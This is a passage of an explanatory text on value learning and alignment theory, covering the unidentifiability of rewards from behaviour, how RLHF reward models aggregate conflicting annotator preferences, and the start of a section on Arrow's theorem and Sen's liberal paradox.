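The observer knows the behaviour π perfectly and has to work out both the planner p and the reward R, which gives one equation with two unknowns. The result depends on the premise that the observer may assume nothing about the planner in advance, since the ways in which people go wrong are part of what the observer is trying to learn. Under that premise, even perfect knowledge of behaviour cannot rule out any reward, because for every reward there is a possible planner that ignores it and outputs π.

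Suppose Ruth pays for a gym membership, sets her alarm for six and turns it off every morning. Most people would say she wants to be fit but gives too much weight to the next hour in bed. The table compares this account with four others that fit her behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three accounts in the table degenerate.

| Planner | Reward | Ruth, on this account | What a helper should do |
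|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Fitness, with some value on sleep | Wants to exercise and gives in to the warm bed | Help her get up |
| Indifferent: outputs her behaviour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | Wants precisely the life she leads, minute by minute | Keep everything as it is |
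| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | Hates each thing she does and always picks it | Make her do something else |
| The short-sighted planner, reversed | The first reward, negated | Wants to be unfit, and is bad at it | Ruin her health |

Watching her on more mornings won't help, just as watching more games of chess wouldn't explain why the father keeps losing to his daughter. Watching her in other situations won't help either, though it would in the commuter's case.

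A helper who can't identify Ruth's reward can't guarantee low regret either. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that whatever the helper does, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward. Comparing a reward with its negative shows why. Suppose the widest gap any reward allows is 100 points, with the best policy earning 100 and the worst earning 0. A helper whose policy earns 60 has a regret of 40. If all the signs are reversed, the best possible total is 0, the helper earns −60, and the regret is 60. The two regrets always add up to 100, so one of them is at least 50.

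This is a worst case, and the result doesn't show how likely it is. But it means that if the helper assumes nothing about how Ruth plans, observing her gives no better guarantee than not observing her.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

When several theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't eliminate the accounts of Ruth as someone who hates everything she does or as someone who wants nothing, even though both look contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

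Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, and this takes very little extra code. So no planner and reward that fit Ruth can be much simpler than her policy. A programmer can also build the three degenerate pairs from her policy in a few short steps, such as "ignore the input" or "give one point for whatever the policy does", so these pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

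They argue that the sensible pair has to contain much more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods. A planner that captured this bias would have to specify its exact strength in every case and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, which none of the degenerate pairs needs to do.

But program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account of Ruth and every rival takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as finding a maximum or flipping a sign are short. Nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language, but the restriction is hard to dispute, because a language in which flipping a sign took a long program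 would have the answer built into it. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, since the indifferent planner with zero reward runs about as fast as the policy itself.

### How much of the argument survives

The theorem that any reward fits the observed behaviour is certain, given its premise, but the claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. They support it by arguing that human bias is complex, that people's judgements about rationality vary, and that philosophers and economists have not found a simple way to separate values from mistakes.

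The sensible pair could still be the simplest way to generate Ruth's behaviour. If her brain combines something like goals with something like a planner, the shortest program for her policy may do the same, and each degenerate pair would then be that program plus a wrapper. Even a small wrapper could matter, because the usual weighting halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of program length, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the shortest program for a brain could equally have many parts, none of which is clearly the reward.

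This objection doesn't rule out the reversed account of Ruth. Engineers can describe the same task as maximising a reward or minimising a loss, and the two versions take about the same amount of code. Even if the shortest program for Ruth contains a quantity that her planner consistently raises or lowers, we can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants that quantity or dreads it.

The argument doesn't undermine explanation in physics, although a similar one can be made there. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could replace both with a "law" that lists everything that happens. But physicists want to predict experiments they haven't done, and a list of past events is useless for predicting new ones. In Ruth's case, the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. The only question left is what would be good for her, and no prediction about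 her behaviour depends on the answer.

Evidence from inside a person's brain might reveal her values when her behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and believe that she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confident manner that he has the better cards. Her call fits both accounts, but in the first she estimates her chances from the cards, and in the second from Bob's behaviour. An observer who could read her reasoning could tell which was true, if they knew which brain states represented the cards and which represented Bob. Working that out is itself a problem of interpretation, but neuroscience could make progress on it.

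### What has to be added

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that pick out some explanations as reasonable and can't be derived from observation alone. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. Others are that moral values take priority over matters of taste, and that people would want to be rid of their unconscious prejudices. Most people would find the first too obvious to mention, but many would dispute the other two.

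People must use assumptions of this kind all the time. The theorem applies to them as much as to any machine, yet they often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. They don't always agree, however, and Joan Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Still, text is full of judgements about what people wanted and where they went wrong, so a language model can learn to reproduce them. The developer then has to decide whose judgements to trust, which can't be determined from Ruth's behaviour.

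Every account in the table can also explain what Ruth says she wants, because saying it is more behaviour, like the father's protests that he is trying his best. Suppose she says on Sunday evening that she wishes she exercised more. On the greedy account, for example, she earns a point for uttering the sentence.

The theorem therefore still applies to speech, but speech makes the missing assumption much easier to supply. If the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say about their own wishes, the observer can use that one premise to answer thousands of particular questions, including where Ruth thinks she goes wrong. The premise is false when people are being polite or have no opinion, but many useful premises have exceptions, and an observer who accepts this one in general can look for the cases where it fails.

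Reflection is harder to use as evidence of Ruth's values, because what she would say after thinking carefully can depend on what she thinks about. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) asked people about a well-known puzzle involving risky choices, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An observer who relies on Ruth's considered view therefore has to decide which arguments she should hear and when she has heard enough.

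The limit is fundamental for anyone who has only behaviour to go on and makes no assumptions. With modest assumptions, inferring values becomes ordinary estimation, which can go wrong but can also improve. When someone snatches her hand from a hot stove, everyone makes the same assumption, so the theorem has no practical effect. It matters in cases like Ruth's, where one sensible friend might say that she really wants to be fit, another might say that she really wants to sleep and feels guilty about it, and more observations of Ruth won't make them agree.

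### Learning people's mistakes from data

A developer might assume very little about how people plan and try to learn it from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 12 kinds of simulated people who moved around small grids containing good and bad squares. Six were an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, two that discounted the future inconsistently, one that was overconfident about the results of its moves and one that was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network had to learn both how each kind planned and what it wanted. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the goals the network had inferred.

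All their methods had to assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That doesn't rule out the reversed account of Ruth, so they added one of two other assumptions. In one version, they first trained the network on 7,000 tasks in which the simulated person's goals were given, and it then earned an average of 90 per cent of the available reward in new tasks. In the other, the network started as a nearly optimal planner and was adjusted from there, which earned 86 per cent. Both did better than treating everyone as optimal (67 per cent) or as noisily rational (80 per cent).

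Without either addition, the network earned 2.6 per cent. The figure was the same for all 12 kinds of simulated person, which suggests that the goals it inferred depended on almost nothing about the person it had observed. Yet this network was the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal planner's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the network that had started out nearly optimal. As the theorem would lead one to expect, it had learned to predict people's behaviour while learning almost nothing about their goals.

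Learning the planner also had a drawback, because the neural networks planned only approximately. When the simulated person really was optimal, an exact model of optimal planning earned 98 per cent, about ten points more than the networks. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning people's biases was smaller than this loss. The loss is an engineering limit, and better networks may well have reduced it since 2019. But no network can replace the added assumptions, and in real life someone has to supply the 7,000 tasks with known goals.

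### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

The exact model was also fragile. Its share of the reward fell from 98 to 9 per cent when the otherwise optimal person made random mistakes. Any assumption about human planning will be wrong somewhere, so the reliability of the inferred values depends heavily on how quickly small errors grow.

Wrong assumptions about how a person is irrational seem to hinder inference more than the irrationality itself. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), a program that knew how a person was irrational could often infer the reward well, and sometimes the irrationality even helped. Inference was much less accurate when the program wrongly treated everyone as noisily rational. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away, and the program infers that the nearby reward must be nearly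 as good. A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper buys peanuts because the shop has run out of cashews, a system that assumes cashews were available will infer that she prefers peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme cases, such an error leads the system to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

Theorists disagree about how much errors in the model of a person matter. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in this model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But their construction is artificial, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the points the observer happens to see. They also prove that better models of people guarantee better inferences if behaviour responds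 smoothly to the reward, in a sense they define. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the error in the model.

They tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model more like the real players, its estimate of the players' goal steadily improved. But the reward in this game was a single number, the position of the pad, which leaves little room for the ambiguities that arise in other uses of IRL. The proof likewise assumes that only one reward fits the data best.

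Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, drop that assumption and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. If the observer has the person's discount factor even slightly wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be anywhere near the true one. In the gym loan example, an observer who thinks that the person values tomorrow's points at 99 per cent of today's can't tell whether her reward contains such loans, or how large they are, because at that rate they would be worth nothing to her and wouldn't affect her behaviour. If the right figure is 98 per cent, a loan of 990 points against 1,000 tomorrow is worth 10 points, and a large enough loan outweighs everything else in the reward. The guarantee also fails if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions lead to results.

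This result shows only what could happen, and it relies on rewards with enormous hidden loans, which few people's wishes resemble. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such rewards might avoid the problem, though the observer would have to be sure of not excluding the true one. Their measure of error also ignores how strongly people care, so reversing a faint preference counts as much as reversing a strong one. Some errors are harmless. For example, an observer who assumes people are noisily rational can be completely wrong about how noisy they are and still rank every policy correctly. The two groups' results are compatible because accuracy can improve steadily in ordinary cases while no guarantee covers the rest. That may be good enough for recommending films, but it is much less reassuring for a system that will make irreversible decisions.

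People who are still learning what they like present a further difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of learner. The first eventually does nearly as well as if she had always chosen the best option. An observer can find her favourite by assuming that it is whatever she chose last. But no method can guarantee to recover how much she values the other options, however long the observer watches, because she may stop choosing them before her choices reveal it. A viewer who now watches only thrillers, for example, may like musicals almost as much or hate them. The second kind of learner keeps choosing at random among all the options, with better ones more likely, so her choices eventually reveal their relative values if the observer knows how random her choices are.

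### Predicting a choice and knowing what is good for someone

Economists use inferred rewards to judge policies as well as to predict their effects. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers estimated Danish consumers' preferences for cars and calculated that lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on petrol would make most citizens better off. Predictions of how many cars people would buy can be checked against sales figures, but the conclusion that people would be better off assumes that they buy the cars that suit them. If buyers systematically underestimate what they will spend on petrol, the same purchases imply different benefits.

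What is good for people by their own standards is what best serves their own values, not what they will do or what someone else thinks they should want. A model can predict a person's choices very well without containing any information about what serves that person's values. It could predict perfectly that Ruth will turn off the alarm and still provide no basis for deciding whether to wake her.

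Gorman and Armstrong use a simulation to show how far people's behaviour can differ from their values. A recommendation system picks one video a day from 1,000 for each of 150 simulated users. Each user has five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, and is more likely to finish a video that matches either, but benefits only from a match with the preferences. When a system with complete information about the users picked videos to maximise viewing, they finished about 77 per cent of them. On average, this left users worse off than if they had done something else, with a score of −2.4. When a system picked the video each user would most enjoy, users finished only 46 per cent, but the score was +3. The researchers chose the scoring, including the value of doing something else, so the exact numbers mean little. But both systems had complete information about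 the users, so the difference came entirely from their objectives.

The same distinction helps to define manipulation. If an advert makes people buy something, a system that reads values directly from behaviour will conclude that they wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system overrides people's values when it puts them in situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward. Applying this test requires knowing the reward. The test also counts leaving people to make their own mistakes against the system, so even a system that knew exactly what Ruth wanted would have reason to make the decision about the gym for her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework doesn't yet include self-determination, so a developer who wants Ruth to decide for herself has to add it as a further normative assumption.

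## What a single reward model does with disagreement

Most chatbot developers fit a single reward model to all their annotators' comparisons of responses, rather than trying to infer values from behaviour. If the annotators want different things, the fit also determines how much each person's preference counts. To see how, suppose every annotator has a stable ranking of the responses and reports it honestly.

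### The Borda theorem

Suppose there is a third response to the user whose brother wants another loan. Response A advises lending only what the user could afford to lose, B advises a kind refusal, and C advises refusing and lecturing the brother about his debts. This time, 60 of the 100 annotators favour lending and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40 oppose lending and rank them B, C, A. All 100 prefer the kind refusal to the lecture.

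A response's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. A scores 0.6, because 60 per cent of the annotators prefer it to B and 60 per cent prefer it to C. B scores 0.7, because 40 per cent prefer it to A and 100 per cent prefer it to C. C scores 0.2. B therefore ranks first, although 60 per cent of the annotators prefer A to B.

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives the same order. Suppose that the developer knows how the annotators split on every pair, and that the model can give each response any score. Write P(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and σ for the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a lead in score into a probability. At the best fit, a small change in the score of y cannot reduce the loss. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

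average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side increases with r(y), and it is the same function of r(y) for every response if a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

In the loan example, the fit puts B ahead of A by 0.31 and ahead of C by 1.55.

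| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Every individual prediction is wrong, but the predictions for each response have the correct average. The two predictions for response A, 42 and 78 per cent, average 60 per cent, which is also the average of its real results.

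Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. According to Halpern and colleagues, Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated it for RLHF. The common complaint that a single reward model simply follows the majority is correct when there are only two responses, but the theorem shows that the majority can lose when there are three or more.

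The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that the correspondence may not be exact in practice. For example, developers may collect more comparisons of long or controversial responses, and different annotators may judge different pairs. Training then still weighs people's preferences in some way, but nobody has described how.

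### Hidden context

Disagreement between people is one case of a wider problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects an annotator's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". This includes the annotator's identity, a passing mood and the standard the annotator was applying. Reward model training therefore also uses Borda score to combine the judgements of annotators who read "helpful" in different ways, even if they would have agreed about a more exact question.

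One of their examples is an imaginary chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms students who can't afford college without the grant. A reward model that received the student's income as an input could score the information higher for poor students than for well-off ones.

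They also tested the effect of mixing two standards. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged about half the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the rest by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and another on both halves. They then gave each model pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

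| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

The model trained on both halves did reasonably well on ordinary requests, where the two standards seldom conflict. They do conflict on jailbreaks, and the model had no information about which should take priority. A single score could still handle this conflict. The developer knew which standard the annotators had applied to each comparison, and could have fitted a score for each standard and combined them into one by a deliberate rule, such as refusing whenever the harm score is bad enough. If annotators apply different standards without saying so, the developer first has to detect the problem, and Siththaranjan and colleagues propose doing this with reward models that output a range of scores.

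### When the compromise is reasonable

There is a good case for B in the loan example, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 people would rather the user lecture the brother than lend to him. If each step up a person's ranking is worth the same to everyone, A is worth an average of 1.2 steps above the bottom and B is worth 1.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that the fitted model ranks responses by average benefit if people's valuations vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because its value varies much more between students than the value of most advice does.

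Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptance over strong support. That is sensible for a default answer on a divisive subject that goes to millions of people, but less attractive when people want something distinctive. A joke that half the annotators love and half dislike can lose to one that everybody finds mildly amusing, and critics have long complained that the rule rewards blandness.

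The case for B also depends on why C was among the responses. The developer learns from C that opponents of lending rank A below even a bad refusal. But nobody chose C for this purpose. A language model happened to write it, and might as easily have written D, which advises lending whatever the brother asks for. Suppose that supporters of lending rank the responses A, D, B, and opponents rank them B, A, D.

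| Responses compared | A's Borda score | B's Borda score | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| A, B and C (a harsh refusal) | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| A, B and D (a reckless loan) | 0.80 | 0.40 | A |
| A, three near-copies of A, B and C | 0.54 | 0.52 | A |

No annotator changed their mind about A and B between rows. B gained from appearing beside a worse refusal, and A gained from appearing beside a worse way of lending. In RLHF, the starting model usually writes the responses, so the kinds of responses it tends to produce affect which view wins.

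Annotators can exploit this too. If 21 of the 60 who favour lending pretended to prefer the lecture to the kind refusal, B's Borda score would fall to just under 0.6 and A would come first.

### Near-duplicates

In the last row of the table, A wins because it appears in four versions. Language models often produce near-copies like these by rewording an answer or reordering its points. A developer can delete exact copies, but deciding when two different texts give the same answer is harder.

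In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding near-copies can change the standard fit, however close they are to the original. They illustrate this with descriptions of Paris. The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance received the highest average reward at first, but those about art did after the researchers added near-copies.

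Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response before fitting. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and a response's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response. When a near-copy is added, it takes most of its weight from the original, and the other weights hardly change. They prove that the fitted scores then hardly change either, as long as annotators value similar responses similarly. In the Paris test, the weighted rewards were roughly the same with and without the copies. In the loan example, if the four versions of A together had the weight of one response, B would come first again.

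So this fault comes from the usual way of fitting a reward model, not from using single scores. The remedy requires someone to decide what makes two responses similar, and its proof assumes many comparisons for every pair. In practice a response often appears in only one comparison, so Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses. They also note that one constructed example doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in real datasets. The weights can't remove the effect of C, because a harsh refusal is not a copy of a kind one.

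### Majority labels and strong optimisation

Developers often have several annotators judge each pair, keep the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. This changes the voting rule. When the reward model is fitted with every comparison counted as a clear win for one side, its scores follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. In the loan example, A beats both B and C, and B beats only C, so A comes first and the model now recommends lending. The recommendation changed only because the developer rounded 60 per cent up to 100. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems have used majority labels.

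The Copeland rule is less affected by a response like C, but it treats a majority of 51 per cent the same as one of 99 per cent. It wouldn't help the students who need the Pell Grant, because they would lose every vote on whether to mention it.

Policy training then magnifies the lead of whichever response scores highest. If the starting model gives the three responses equal chances and β, the strength of optimisation, is 1, the ordinary fit produces a model that answers B 51 per cent of the time, A 38 per cent and C 11 per cent. With β at 10, it answers B 95 per cent of the time and A about 5 per cent. B's lead of 0.31 over A, which corresponds to a predicted split of 58 to 42, has made B a near-certain answer. Researchers call this preference collapse. It usually suppresses minority views, such as that of the 27 of 100 annotators who favoured refusing the loan, but here it suppresses the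 view of 60.

Developers can weaken the effect by optimising less, but the model then gives more answers that are plainly worse. With β at 1, it lectures the user's brother in one answer out of nine, although every annotator prefers the kind refusal. The same setting controls how much disagreement survives and how many of these worse answers do, because the reward model can give a response that divides people the same score as one that is merely mediocre.

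### Unanimous preferences that the score reverses

The Borda order never reverses a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers response A to response B, A beats every other response at least as often as B does. But the theorem assumes that each response can have any score, and a real reward model computes scores from a limited set of shared parameters. Changing a parameter to improve one score also changes others.

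Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such model, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that with any of a broad family of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss, the best-fitting model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. It can also contradict the majority on some pair of responses even when majority preferences form a consistent ranking that the model can express.

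Their counterexample has two features, which we can think of as detail and warmth. A majority of annotators value both equally, and the rest care only about having less detail. The three main responses have 2, 1 and 0 units of detail and 1, 1 and 0 units of warmth. The majority ranks them in that order, and the minority in reverse. The same share of annotators prefers the higher response at each step down the majority's ranking, so the best fit makes the two gaps in score equal. But the first step removes one unit of detail and no warmth, while the second removes one unit of each, so the gaps can be equal only if warmth has a weight of zero.

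Each response also has a near-twin. The twin of the last response has very slightly less detail and slightly more warmth, with the difference in warmth twice the difference in detail. Both groups prefer the twin, the majority for its warmth and the minority for its brevity. The fitted score ranks the twin lower because the score in effect counts only detail. This mistake adds almost nothing to the loss, since a nearly tied pair contributes about 0.69 whichever response scores higher.

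For the same reason, the counterexample is less alarming than it sounds. The two responses that the reward model ranks in the wrong order are almost identical and have almost the same score, so a trained policy would hardly treat them differently. The proof shows that a reward model isn't guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences, but not that real reward models override important ones.

Larger models don't automatically solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend the result to scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and to neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. They treat the voters as written principles rather than people, because a few principles will agree about a pair of responses much more often than a crowd of annotators will. A reward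 model could then prefer a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than the alternative. The number of responses needed for their neural network counterexample grows with the cube of the network's width, so a network large enough to fit every response separately would escape it. Few developers can count on that, since the possible responses to a prompt are practically unlimited.

Several methods reduce or remove these reversals. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that builds the ranking from the top in Copeland order, placing a response only if a weighted sum of features can still rank it there without reversing a unanimous preference. If every annotator's own ranking also fits a weighted sum, the rule protects unanimous preferences, and majority preferences when these are consistent. Ge and colleagues also prove that no rule for such scores can protect unanimity if it uses only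 which side has the majority, so taking majority labels isn't enough. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary fitting method and change the data. Their approach protects unanimous preferences for weighted sums when the feature differences between compared responses are equal in length and spread evenly over all directions, although the fit can still contradict a consistent majority. Real datasets are nothing like this, but developers have some control over which pairs they collect.

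*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) makes no assumption about the annotators or the choice of pairs. Its method adds a separate adjustment to each response's score, just large enough to respect the unanimous preferences and as many of the majority ones as are consistent. New responses have no adjustment, so a second version of the method also penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong without the adjustments. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, that weighted sum by itself violated only 16 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

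### Minorities under a single score

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for diverse preferences. Suppose that the annotators fall into two groups, that one of them makes up a share s of the total, and that d measures how far apart the groups' preferences are. Pooling the data produces an average of the two groups, which lies a distance of (1 − s) × d from this group's preferences. When 73 annotators chose to lend and 27 chose to refuse, the pooled figure of 73 per cent was 27 points from the majority's own figure and 73 points from the minority's. From this the researchers derive a minimum distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those of a model fitted to the group alone:

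distance ≥ d(1 − s) / 4D

where D is a limit on the size of the features. A second theorem gives a minimum for how much worse the group fares under the shared policy than under a policy trained for it alone. This minimum is larger for small and distinctive groups, and it grows with the strength of optimisation.

The theorem is correct about pooling, but "impossibility" overstates what it proves. It compares a shared policy with a separate policy for each group. If the groups want different things, no shared policy, even a perfectly fair compromise, can do as well for everyone as those separate policies.

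Their experiment shows a failure that was easier to avoid. They used film reviews and two simulated groups. The majority wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short text and didn't care about sentiment. After ordinary RLHF, the small language model GPT-2 wrote very positive text but didn't keep it short. A short, positive review would have satisfied both groups, and a single score that rewarded both qualities would have led the model to write one. But the pooled comparisons contained only a weak signal in favour of brevity, so training optimised for positive sentiment instead.

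To protect the minority, the researchers first divide the annotators into groups without knowing in advance who belongs together. An algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the reward model that best fits their choices and refitting each reward model to the people assigned to it. The researchers then train a single policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In their tests with GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B, this worked better than existing methods.

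Helping the worst-off group requires comparing rewards between groups, and comparisons of responses don't provide a common scale. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores changes no predictions, but it can change which group appears to be worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a scale. The rule also ignores group size, so a tiny group that is hard to please can determine the outcome. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a less extreme choice. If the developer knows each person's benefit from each response, and benefits are weighted sums of features, the developer can maximise average benefit subject to a limit on how much anyone may be harmed. Setting the strictest limit that some policy can still meet is equivalent to protecting the worst-off person regardless of the effect on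 average benefit.

### What no single score can represent

Majority labels, weights for near-copies and the ranking rule of Ge and colleagues remove some faults while still giving each response one score, so those faults must come from the usual way of fitting scores. But a single score also has limits that don't depend on how a developer fits it.

A single score doesn't distinguish indifference from conflict. If two responses have equal scores, everyone may find them equally good, or half the annotators may love the first and hate the second while the other half feel the opposite. Scores also always form a consistent order, but a group's preferences may not. Suppose that two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To predict these results, A's score would have to be 0.69 above B's, B's 0.69 above C's, and C's 0.69 above A's, which is impossible.

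Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's avoidable prediction error exactly into two parts. One part arises because the model represents different responses as the same, and a richer representation reduces it. The other arises because no set of scores fits the preferences among the responses the model does distinguish, and it tends to grow as a richer representation reveals more cycles. For instance, a model that represents A and C as the same has no cycle to fit, but it wrongly predicts an even split between them.

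In tests on people's preferences about jokes and sushi, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail. This is weaker evidence for using coarse representations than it appears, because a richer representation that keeps every distinction in a coarser one can reproduce all of its scores, so its best possible fit is at least as good. Any rise in total error as detail increases must come from how they fitted or restricted the scores. Their division of the error does show that some error will remain, however good the representation, as long as the group's preferences contain cycles.

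These are limits on describing people's preferences, and they matter less for training a policy than one might expect. In the ideal case, a developer can run the formula that turns scores into a trained policy backwards. For any policy that gives every response some chance, the score

(1/β) × log(desired probability / starting probability)

will produce it. With suitable scores, the model could advise lending 60 per cent of the time, refuse kindly in nearly all the other cases, and almost never recommend the lecture. So using a single score doesn't restrict what the model can be trained to do, but everyone who asks about a loan still faces the same probabilities, and the developer needs a rule for choosing them.

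## Whether any rule can combine conflicting preferences fairly

Social choice theorists have looked for a fair rule for combining conflicting preferences since the eighteenth century. Their best-known result came in 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow listed a few conditions that a fair rule for combining rankings ought to meet and proved that no rule meets them all. Some writers have concluded that aligning one AI system with a whole society is impossible, but that follows only if the system has to meet every condition.

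### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a language model writes three responses to the user whose brother wants another loan. They advise lending what the user can afford to lose, refusing kindly, or paying the brother's most urgent bill directly. Each annotator ranks the three, and a rule turns the annotators' rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow's conditions are these:

1. Any rankings. The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
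2. Unanimity. If everyone prefers lending to refusing, the collective ranking puts lending above refusing.
3. Independence. The collective order of lending and refusing depends only on how each person ranks those two. Opinions about paying the bill make no difference to it.
4. Consistency. If lending is above refusing and refusing is above paying the bill, lending is above paying the bill.
5. No dictator. There is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

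Majority voting on each pair of responses meets every condition except consistency. The Borda rule, which an ordinary reward model follows in the ideal case, meets every condition except independence.

We can see why the conditions clash by looking at decisive groups. A group of annotators is decisive if the collective ranking agrees with them whenever they all prefer one response to another, whatever everyone else thinks. The unanimity condition makes the group of all annotators decisive. We can then split a decisive group into two halves and suppose that people rank the responses as follows.

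| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 1 | Lend | Refuse | Pay the bill |
| Half 2 | Refuse | Pay the bill | Lend |
| Everyone else | Pay the bill | Lend | Refuse |

Both halves prefer refusing to paying the bill, so the collective ranking must put refusing above paying. If it also puts lending above paying, half 1 has prevailed against everybody else, because nobody outside half 1 prefers lending to paying. Otherwise lending is also below refusing, and half 2 has prevailed against everybody else, because nobody outside half 2 prefers refusing to lending.

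If half 1 prevailed, then by independence it can put lending above paying the bill against all opposition, no matter what anyone thinks of other responses. Now suppose we add a lecture that everyone ranks below paying the bill. The collective ranking must put lending above paying and paying above the lecture, so it must put lending above the lecture, even if everyone outside half 1 disagrees. Repeating this step with other responses makes half 1 decisive on every pair. We can then keep splitting the decisive group in the same way until it is a single person, who is a dictator.

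### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970, Amartya Sen found a clash that doesn't involve independence. Two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, then a scandalous novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most likes the idea of Prude having to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and thinks it would be a waste if nobody did.

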